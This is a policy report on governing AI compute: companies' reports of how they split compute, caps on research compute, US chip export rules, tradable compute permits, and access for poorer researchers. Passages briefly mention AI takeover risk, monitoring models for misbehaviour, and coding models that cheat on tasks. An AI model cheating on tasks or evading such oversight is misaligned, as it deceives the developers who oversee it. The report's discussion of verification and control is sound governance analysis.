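| Research and development (R&D) | Code and datasets; links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents it started |
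| Inference for customers | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the results feed into training |
| Inference inside the company | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and links to any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and links to the jobs it watches |

Next, the company converts its different chips to a common unit and adds up the hours. It sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count any work that helps make models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running any internal inference that supports these. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare chips or new cabinets not yet in use.

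It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, chip conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. Dean and Larsen want the report to go through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California already requires from large developers, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this work into two checks: whether the compute the auditor can see was used as claimed, and whether the company used any compute the auditor cannot see.

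### The example

Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with an imaginary company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research. Their blog version gives the figures for both cases.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% (inferred) |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
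| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Capabilities in total** | **66%** | **20%** |

The 64 and 66 per cent figures are both for the company before the change. The 66 per cent figure seems to include the customer traffic that the company later trains on, because the shares add up to 100 per cent only if that traffic has its own row. The same reasoning gives the 1 per cent in the last column.

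### Does almost every limit need such accounts?

Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, other than switching the chips off, depends on these disclosures. If a company had to wait nine months before using a new model in its own research, an auditor would have to know which model every internal job runs, tell internal jobs from customers' jobs, and make sure that no chips are missing from the log. The company could break the rule on chips the auditor did not know about. Hidden chips could also be used to evade a ban on large training runs or a duty to monitor models for misbehaviour.

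The argument is convincing about the need to account for all the chips, but weaker about the need to sort jobs by purpose. Shavit's snapshots could reveal a training run above a limit, and slow links between groups of chips could prevent one, without anyone deciding what the run was for. Lifland allows for this objection but argues that the accounts would still be worth having, because limits on training runs are not enough. The check for unseen compute also needs evidence from outside the company, such as a compute register or cloud providers' invoices, because the company could leave chips out of its log.

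Developers are discussing limits that would depend on the model instead. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company stop at agreed limits until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would use several measurements, including pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also describes drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A limit on loss alone would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds, and an auditor would still need to know that the company had disclosed every model.

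### The software overhang

Suppose a regulator delays large training runs by a year but does not restrict research. Researchers keep finding better algorithms in small experiments, and when the delay ends they can use them all in one run. Lifland calls this store of unused improvements a "software overhang". It could cause a sudden jump in capability, and other countries or companies could steal the improvements during the delay.

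The jump could be large. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a year of stored improvements has the same effect as 2.8 times as much compute. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, a year of improvements would have the same effect as eight times as much compute.

Models of very fast AI progress give the idea partial support. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* modelled a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up further progress. Retraining made this period about twice as long if the initial training run took 30 days, and about three times as long if it took 100 days. Training runs are therefore a bottleneck, and delaying them should buy time, but the acceleration still happened in the model.

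The overhang could also be smaller than the simple calculation suggests. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists ways better models speed up later work, for example by earning revenue and attracting investors and researchers. If that is right, holding back new models would also slow the research that builds the overhang.

Lifland's remedy is to slow the research itself, but this can leave a different overhang, because a cap on research compute reduces the store of ideas but leaves plenty of chips available to exploit them. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* concludes that, if very capable AI is near, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly increase the top speed of later progress, because reducing one overhang increases others, such as unused investment. The company in the example could raise the share of its compute used for capabilities from 20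 back to 66 per cent as soon as it left the scheme, more than tripling its capabilities compute. AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, made the same point about international agreements, where unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff after an agreement collapsed.

### Caps on the share spent on research

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid AI self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place. They stress that they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

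The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested minimum shares instead: 70 per cent of compute for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also favours a hard cap on R&D compute. It describes token taxes, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses as unattractive on their own.

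It is hard to predict how much a cap would slow research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubted that compute caps alone would be enough. The compute needed for improvements that took significant resources doubled each year, so a fixed cap should restrict research more over time. But a cap on the share of compute used for research rises as a company adds chips. A company that quadrupled its chips under a 15 per cent cap could do as much research as it previously could with 60 per cent of its compute.

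A California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, SB 27, would create such a cap from April 2027, at a percentage still to be decided. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they found several flaws:

- The cap covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones.
- Each developer may choose its own way of measuring compute, and would naturally choose the one that gives the lowest research share.
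- Independent verification of the reports on compute use would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

The last flaw is serious because, for those 18 months, the state would have to rely on figures from the companies the cap is meant to restrain.

### Safety research, capabilities research and relabelling

A method for detecting when a coding model cheats can also help train a better coding model. Under a cap, a company would want to call work on this method safety research. AI Futures Project expected most research to both advance safety and improve capabilities, and thought a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two, partly because the company knows much more about the work.

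Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will exactly separate capabilities research from other work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that use very little compute. They reject the simplest robust rule, which would count everything a company does, because they think companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety and because giving customers access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

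Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting standards should be hard to game but should not discourage companies from reducing risk. If safety work counts towards the cap, it competes for compute with the research that earns the company money, and the company will probably favour that research.

The AI Futures Project suggested making companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with compute set aside for safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This would discourage misuse, but companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent of compute for safety, low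 enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it.

Dean and Larsen rely more on spot checks. Each report would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to mislabelled projects, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 2 per cent did, the chance would fall to 45 per cent. Somebody would still have to recognise the mislabelled project as capabilities research from its description.

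### Private customers and compute elsewhere

Some customers do not allow the developer to keep what they send. For their jobs, the log would record the model and the number of tokens but no transcript. An auditor might then be unable to tell a bank's traffic from the developer's own research run through a friendly company's account. AI Futures Project suggested using AI auditors for sensitive material, since their memory can be erased afterwards. But without a stored transcript, the AI would have to read the traffic in real time, and these customers might object to that too.

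A developer could also pay another company to generate training data or run experiments on chips that nobody reports. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty for such outsourcing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues see the same gap in SB 27, under which a start-up could do AI research with a large developer's models without any of it counting towards the developer's cap.

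The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company does not outsource capabilities work, so that the report would be false if the company did. Outsiders could also compare a company's declared total compute with the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which cover five large developers and include rented compute. This comparison might reveal a very large omission, but not a modest one.

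### How large an error auditors would leave

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even with those incentives. They do not specify in their summary of these measures what the 6 per cent is a share of, and the size of the error depends heavily on that.

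If the 6 per cent error is a share of all compute, a company with one million H100-equivalents could leave 60,000 of them unaccounted for. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days. If the error is a share of only the compute reported as capabilities work, which is 20 per cent of the total in the example, 12,000 chips could be unaccounted for and the same run would take about 24 days. In practice, part of the error would come from small mistakes spread over thousands of jobs, and nobody could combine that compute into one training run.

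Either error would be acceptable in a scheme that only aims to slow research. On the less favourable reading, a company that reported 20 per cent might really be using 26 per cent, which is still far below 66. But both errors are too large for a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, because a company could hide an entire banned run within the margin.

### What developers have disclosed so far

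Two months before the proposal, Anthropic published a first set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including a snapshot of how it divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

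Between 13 and 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute, and research done by AI took about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The imaginary company in the example initially spends a similar share of its R&D on work other than capabilities, at 4 of 68 percentage points. But Anthropic's percentages cover only one week of its R&D, so they do not show what share of all its compute went to capabilities.

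Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggests how that might work. Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there had been redactions, but readers could not check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

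Critics doubt that the wider plan is ready. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks for a much simpler first step, which is to disclose how much compute was used to train each model. Companies already know these numbers and could publish them immediately. The figures would help outsiders follow the growth of training runs, but would not cover the compute used for the experiments that a cap on research is meant to limit.

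### Audits between rival states

An auditor working within one country can rely on courts, fines and whistleblowers. A foreign government can't rely on these to check a company, let alone a military laboratory. AI Futures Project therefore expects an agreement between the United States and China to require deeper access than a domestic scheme, and hardware checks that could withstand a state trying to defeat them. The two governments would also have to agree on the auditors, and neither would probably let the other's companies redact evidence the way Anthropic did with METR.

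*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a possible replacement for a trusted auditor. Network recorders and a guarded cluster, like those proposed for checking workloads, would produce a report in a pre-agreed format. The method suits reporting compute shares well because the report needs only a few percentages. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

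The categories would probably have to be simpler, too. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought that outsiders could already verify the split between training and inference, or would soon be able to. But a power meter can't detect whether an experiment was meant to improve safety, and two rivals could argue about that indefinitely. They could more easily agree on a minimum share of compute for serving customers and count everything else as capabilities research. To protect safety work, they could exempt projects whose code and results both sides can read.

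They would also need a procedure for handling discrepancies, which would be routine if every large developer reported every two weeks. Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps for responding to an alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the procedure must end in a finding of either error or malice, because a cheater has little to fear if it can always blame a malfunction.

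Even with perfect audits, China might not be satisfied with a limit only on the share of compute that each country uses for research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both countries devoted 15 per cent of their compute to research, the United States would still have about nine times as much research compute.

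## Limiting how much compute countries and companies may have

A state that controls the supply of chips can limit how many other countries have by refusing to sell to them, which is the only method governments have tried so far. Rival states could also agree to cap compute, with or without letting countries and companies trade the right to own chips under the cap. A cap on the share of compute used for research, by contrast, does not change how many chips each country has.

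### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

Under an export licence system, a company must ask its government for permission before it ships a chip abroad. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this system to most of the world through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule is the fullest attempt yet to give each country a quota of compute.

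The quota was measured in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it does twice as many 8-bit operations per second but each counts half as much. An international standard could use the same unit, because a seller can't change an H100's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

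| Group | Members | Limit on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No quota |
| Tier 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Almost nothing |

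The middle tier existed mainly because of China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS could not police every shipment, so it tried to reduce the surplus of chips abroad that might end up in China.

Countries and companies could obtain chips beyond the quota in several ways. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the quota. A country that signed an agreement with the United States could double its quota. Companies could apply to become "validated end users", which let them buy more in return for security measures. A validated company based in Tier 1 could install chips abroad without using up the host country's quota, if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in Tier 1 and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep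 at least half in the United States. A validated company based in Tier 2 could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over roughly two years.

To qualify, companies had to guard their buildings and networks, vet their staff and limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers. They also had to report regularly where their chips were, which would have given BIS part of a compute register.

The exceptions were large compared with the quota. An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than all of Malaysia's ordinary buyers could import in three years. Thirty small buyers ordering 1,700 H100s each would also have exceeded a country's full quota in one year, and some of them could have been shell companies. So the quota limited a country's independent supply more than the amount of compute on its territory.

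The limit was also too high to prevent dangerous training by itself. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several laws, in about 58 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 19 months.

### Why the United States withdrew the quotas

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* criticised the quotas for defying market logic and said they might soon be obsolete. It also pointed out that the tiers split the European Union's single market, since Germany had no quota and Poland did. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the next administration keep a tiered system but treat India, Israel and Poland better. It also recommended acting more firmly against smuggling and using chip access as a bargaining tool.

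The Trump administration dropped the rule. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). After protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Nobody therefore knows whether the quotas would have kept chips out of China, or whether Tier 2 countries would have accepted them or looked for other suppliers.

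American policy then shifted towards selling more abroad. In the same month, the government announced large AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both Tier 2 countries. It later set up a programme to promote exports of American AI technology. According to the Institute for Progress, the programme is meant to persuade other countries to adopt American systems before they adopt Chinese ones.

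### Chip sales to China in 2026

In January 2026 BIS also relaxed its policy on exporting advanced chips to China. It had been rejecting almost all applications, but a rule in the Federal Register (2026) let it judge some case by case. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but the newer B200's TPP is too high, at about 36,000.

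The seller must certify that exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. The buyer must check the identity of anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. If Americans bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000. Applying China's 10 per cent share to Stanford HAI's world total gives very roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents in China at the start of the year, so 500,000 more would add almost 30 per cent.

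This quota is an odd limit on Chinese compute because it rises with American demand for older chips. It also applies to each product separately, so AMD's comparable chip has its own quota. The quota's purpose is to put American buyers first, and it does that better than it limits China.

### The tightening of November 2026

The January rule dealt with chips that go to China but did little about Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

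The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass chips on. Shipments to American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the United States now restricts the customers and countries it distrusts and no longer has general quotas.

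A customer could still split its order among several data centres. BIS counts sites together if they are networked to work as one, but the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and an operator may not know what its customer rents elsewhere. A single site just below the threshold would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so Chinese companies could train small and medium-sized models abroad even if everyone followed the rule.

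The rule may not last. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), it came out days before a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, while officials were arguing over chip sales. Counting the Diffusion Rule, the US government has made four major changes of direction in under two years. Data centres take years to plan and pay for, so these changes make it hard for other countries to rely on American chips, whatever the current rules are.

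### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI or helped Chinese chip-making?

Supporters of the controls point to America's large lead in compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI, and argues that a lack of chips is holding Chinese developers back. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. But CNAS (2025), a report by a Washington think tank, also says that the controls hinder China, and predicts that they will widen the gap in capability.

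Critics reply that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives DeepSeek as an example. Its engineers matched leading models at much lower cost by designing models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token and compress the data they keep in memory. This is good evidence that a chip shortage does not stop progress, but weaker evidence that the controls failed, because DeepSeek could have done more with the same methods and more chips. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so American companies could use them on their much larger clusters.

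Critics also say that the controls guarantee Chinese chip-makers a market. CNAS itself warned that China's investment could eventually create a supply chain that the United States does not control. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output this year at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If that percentage doubled every year, Huawei would catch up in four to five years. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before the controls of October 2022, so they can't be the only cause of whatever growth there is.

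Nobody can observe what China would have built without the American export controls, and smuggling and remote access have weakened them throughout. The controls have probably greatly reduced China's compute so far, but they have probably also given it more reason to make its own. The second effect may matter more for international standards in the long run, because once China can supply itself, American licences will no longer limit its compute, and only a cap that China has accepted could.

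Export licences also do nothing about risks from the country that issues them. They may give American developers a longer lead, which the developers could use to be more careful, but no licence requires them to.

### Limiting the stock or limiting the use

Countries negotiating limits on compute would first have to decide what to limit. They could cap stock, meaning how much compute a country or company may own, or use, meaning what it does with the chips it has. A cap on use might, for example, require 80 per cent of compute to go to customers and leave 20 per cent for research. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested that split in an interview.

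| What the cap limits | What inspectors check | What stays unlimited | What a party can do if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock | The number and type of chips | How the owner uses them | Order new chips and wait for them |
| Production | The output of a few factories | The use of existing chips | Raise output and wait for the chips |
| Cluster speed | How many chips are linked | The number of clusters | Link existing clusters |
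| Use | What all the chips are doing | The size of the stock | Change the workload at once |

A cap on how many chips a country or company may own is easier to check than a cap on how it uses them, because inspectors can count chips without seeing any code. However, a cap on ownership treats a hospital's chips the same as a weapons laboratory's. A cap on use can avoid restricting the hospital, but it depends on workload-checking methods that are still unproven at full scale.

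An agreement that caps only how compute is used also lets countries stockpile chips. Kokotajlo worries that if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. For example, a country might use 20 per cent of its compute for research while its total stock quadruples every year. After two years it would have 16 times as much compute. If it then left the agreement and used all of it for research, its research compute would be 80 times what it was at the start.

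He therefore wants the parties to be able to destroy data centres built after the agreement if it fails. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the AI Futures Project's plan, doubts that the speed of a resumed race is the main danger. If researchers had learned in the meantime how to make AI systems safe, a faster race could still be less risky. That is possible, but it assumes that the racers would stop to use what the researchers had learned. A cap on stock does not rely on that assumption, but it leaves less compute for everything else.

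### Caps on production and on clusters

Production is the easiest thing to cap because so few factories make leading AI chips. A production cap slows the growth of compute without taking chips away from anyone. If a treaty limited production to 10 million H100-equivalents a year, the current world stock of about 17 million would grow by 58 per cent in the first year, 37 per cent in the second and 27 per cent in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

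The treaty would have to limit total performance rather than the number of chips. Ten million B200s have as much total speed as about 23 million H100s, so chip-makers could evade a limit on the number of chips by making faster ones. They could also build up stocks before the cap began, or sell AI hardware as consumer electronics, a risk that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses. The AI Futures Project suggests exempting consumer chips until their production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments would then cap them too or require a design unsuitable for training AI.

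A production cap would burden some countries and companies much more than others. It would make existing chips scarcer and more valuable, benefiting the few American companies that own most of them. New companies and countries without data centres would pay higher prices for the chips still being made. China would also have to accept inspectors in its own chip plants, because otherwise the cap would apply mostly to its rivals.

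Miotti and colleagues propose capping the speed of each cluster at about that of 10,000 H100s. The world's present chips could still fill about 1,700 such clusters, so the cap would slow very large training runs but leave total inference almost unchanged. This suits a treaty aimed at new and more capable models, but it would not prevent a country from running millions of copies of an existing one. No government has tried to cap production or cluster speed by agreement, and the only related evidence comes from export controls.

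### How tradable permits would work

Under a fixed cap, somebody has to decide who gets the chips, and tradable compute permits are one way to make that decision less rigid. Regulators set a total, hand out or sell permits that add up to it, and let the holders trade. A company that can do its work with less compute can sell its spare permits to one that can't. Several governments use this system, called cap-and-trade, to limit pollution, and Bornstein and Bedi cite reviews that found it cut air pollution at low cost.

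Bornstein and Bedi propose a version for AI inference in one country or region. They leave training out because they think a cap on it would harm research, and their aims are lower emissions and more competition, not safety. The regulator gives each large AI company free allowances of electricity for inference:

A = O × B × C

Here A is the company's allowance, O is how much computation it does, B is a benchmark for the energy each operation should take, and C is an adjustment the regulator can use to reward clean energy or punish past violations. Existing pollution schemes have set B at, for example, 90 per cent of the industry average.

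Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computation. The first uses 0.8 units of energy per unit of computation and the second uses 1.2, so the average is 1 and the benchmark is 0.9. With C at 1, each company gets an allowance of 90. The first needs only 80 and can sell 10. The second needs 120, so it is still 20 short after buying those 10. It has to become more efficient, do a sixth less computation or pay a penalty. Companies may save unused allowances for later years.

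This formula encourages efficiency, but it does not really cap compute. A company that doubles its computation also doubles O, and so its allowance. Bornstein and Bedi argue that the number of operations would still fall, and give a mathematical model in which a company uses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

operations, where a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of a permit for one, and k describes how quickly extra computation improves the model's performance. Without permits, b is zero. If k is 1 and the permit costs as much as the operation, the company does 29 per cent less computation. The model amounts to saying that companies buy less of something when its price goes up. It takes the permit price as given and ignores saved allowances, and its allowances do not grow with the company's computation as those in the proposal do.

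To use this design in a safety treaty, regulators would have to change much of it. They would have to fix the total in advance, include training, and forbid companies from saving allowances, since a developer could otherwise save them for years and use them all in one enormous run. Companies might also move to a country without a cap, which Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage" and would prevent by giving out free allowances. An international cap would address it directly, but only if it covered every country where a company could build a large data centre.

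### Who gains from each way of allocating permits

Suppose two countries agree on a combined stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and create one permit for each. Country A has 90 per cent of the existing chips and 20 per cent of the people, and Country B has the rest. These shares roughly match those of the United States and China. As invented values, suppose the first permit is worth $33,000 a year to A and $17,000 to B, after subtracting the cost of the chip. In each country, the value of the next permit falls by $2,000 for every million permits in use there.

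Without a cap, A would use 16.5 million chips and B 8.5 million, or 25 million in all. Under the cap, trading continues until one more permit is worth the same in both countries, which happens when A has 14 million permits and B has 6 million, at a price of $5,000 per permit per year. The table shows the results of three ways of allocating the permits at the start.

| Allocation rule | Permits at the start | Payments each year | A's gain or loss compared with no cap | B's gain or loss compared with no cap |
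|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holdings | A 18 million, B 2 million | B pays A $20 billion | +$14 billion | −$26 billion |
| Population | A 4 million, B 16 million | A pays B $50 billion | −$56 billion | +$44 billion |
| Auction, with the proceeds shared equally | None | A pays $70 billion, B pays $30 billion, and each gets back $50 billion | −$26 billion | +$14 billion |

The cap costs the two countries together about $12 billion a year under every rule, before counting any benefit from greater safety. The choice of rule determines who bears that cost, and the amounts at stake between the countries are several times larger than the cost. With free trade, the rule does not change how many chips each country uses. Similarly, in Bornstein and Bedi's model, the size of a company's allowance affects its income but not its use of compute.

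An auction only moves the dispute from who gets the permits to who gets the proceeds. If the two countries shared the proceeds by population, A would get back $20 billion and B $80 billion, the same outcome as giving out the permits by population.

A rule based on existing holdings also creates a dispute over how much each country holds. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) credits the United States with 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and China with 231,000, which is a small part of the world total. On those figures China has 18 per cent of the two countries' compute, not 10, which in the example would give B about 1.5 million more permits, worth nearly $8 billion a year. Each country would also want to buy as many chips as possible before the count, so a treaty should use a date in the past.

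The example assumes that A and B are willing to trade, which is doubtful for rivals. If they refused, B would be limited to 2 million permits under the existing-holdings rule while A left 1.5 million unused, and the two together would lose another $30 billion a year. Under the population rule, the loss would be about $144 billion. Negotiators who expect little trade should therefore start with an allocation close to what each country would use, and make any payments separately.

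### Permits in the "Plan A" scenario

The most developed proposal for international compute permits is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Larsen, Dean and four colleagues published in July 2026. They call its policy "Plan A" because they are recommending it, not predicting it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, and AI systems at about the level of human experts then transform the economy. The countries in the agreement let their production of chips and robots at most quadruple each year. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

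The cap is very high. The American limit for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, nearly 300 times the world's present stock. The cap is mainly meant to slow an extremely fast economic boom, and the separate restrictions on research are the main means of preventing dangerous models. A government that feared existing models would want a much lower limit.

The 2032 limit also covers 80 million robots, with permits at around $200,000 each. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. It sees no obvious compromise on robots, because the United States would object to a rule based on existing holdings, while a limit per person would reduce China's lead. The United States leads in compute, so a deal that based the limits for both robots and compute on existing holdings would let each country keep its lead. That might be easier to accept than a separate deal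 on either.

Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who works for an AI developer, objects that it would create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that exists only because the state has made something scarce. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that cap-and-trade is the most market-friendly way to limit compute. Both points are fair. Any effective cap creates these rents, and in the two-country example they come to $100 billion a year. If governments gave permits away instead of auctioning them, the companies that received them would keep the rents.

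In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that if AI could do all essential work, chips, robots and other physical capital would be the main limit on growth, and their owners would receive almost all income. Their survey of ways to share that income includes compute permits, but they expect the most lasting effect from broadly shared ownership of capital or from a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

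Permits also make cheating more profitable. At a permit price of $5,000 a year, an owner who kept a chip off the register for five years would save $25,000, about three-quarters of the H100's release price. A lower cap raises the permit price and with it the reward for hiding chips. Trade adds another risk, since a single company that bought a tenth of all compute permits could be dangerous even if the total stayed under the cap. Pollution markets mostly do not have this problem, because it makes little difference to the climate who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide. A treaty would need a limit on how many permits one owner may hold, and a register good enough to show who that owner is.

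## Sharing compute for research and for countries that lack it

Export licences, caps and permits restrict compute. An international standard could also direct some of it to those who can't afford enough, such as university researchers, small companies and governments of poorer countries. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, is one large scheme of this kind that already works across borders. Most others have been promised but are not yet running.

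### What a lack of compute prevents

A research group without chips can use other people's models, but it can't easily retrain them or test them at scale. How much this matters depends on the job. The table applies the usual formulas for counting compute to four examples, assuming H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Job | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing 7-billion-parameter model to a new language, using 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 300 |
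| Collect a million long test answers from a 400-billion-parameter model | 8 × 10²¹ | 5,600 |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 58,000 |
| Train a 400-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 33 million |

These jobs would cost about $900, $17,000, $175,000 and $100 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. A university with a single eight-chip server could do the first in a day and a half. For many languages, 10 billion tokens of good text would be harder to find than the chips.

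Independent safety testers do work like the second job, for example when they look for rare but dangerous answers. It would probably take longer than the table suggests, because chips often run less efficiently in inference than in training. A tester with free compute would still need a model with public weights or the developer's permission.

Countries without compute also have less bargaining power. They often rent from American or Chinese firms, which can bring delays and political conditions, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. In one case, a firm in the United Arab Emirates agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips.

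### Which countries host AI chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where the largest cloud companies keep their GPUs. It sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips in public clouds.

The same Oxford researchers later found 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large, connected data centres. Only 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. American companies ran 87 of the regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, which gives the number of countries as 32 rather than 33.

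These counts cover only public clouds, so a country in the "desert" may still have a university supercomputer or a company's private cluster. They also give a small cloud region the same weight as a huge one.

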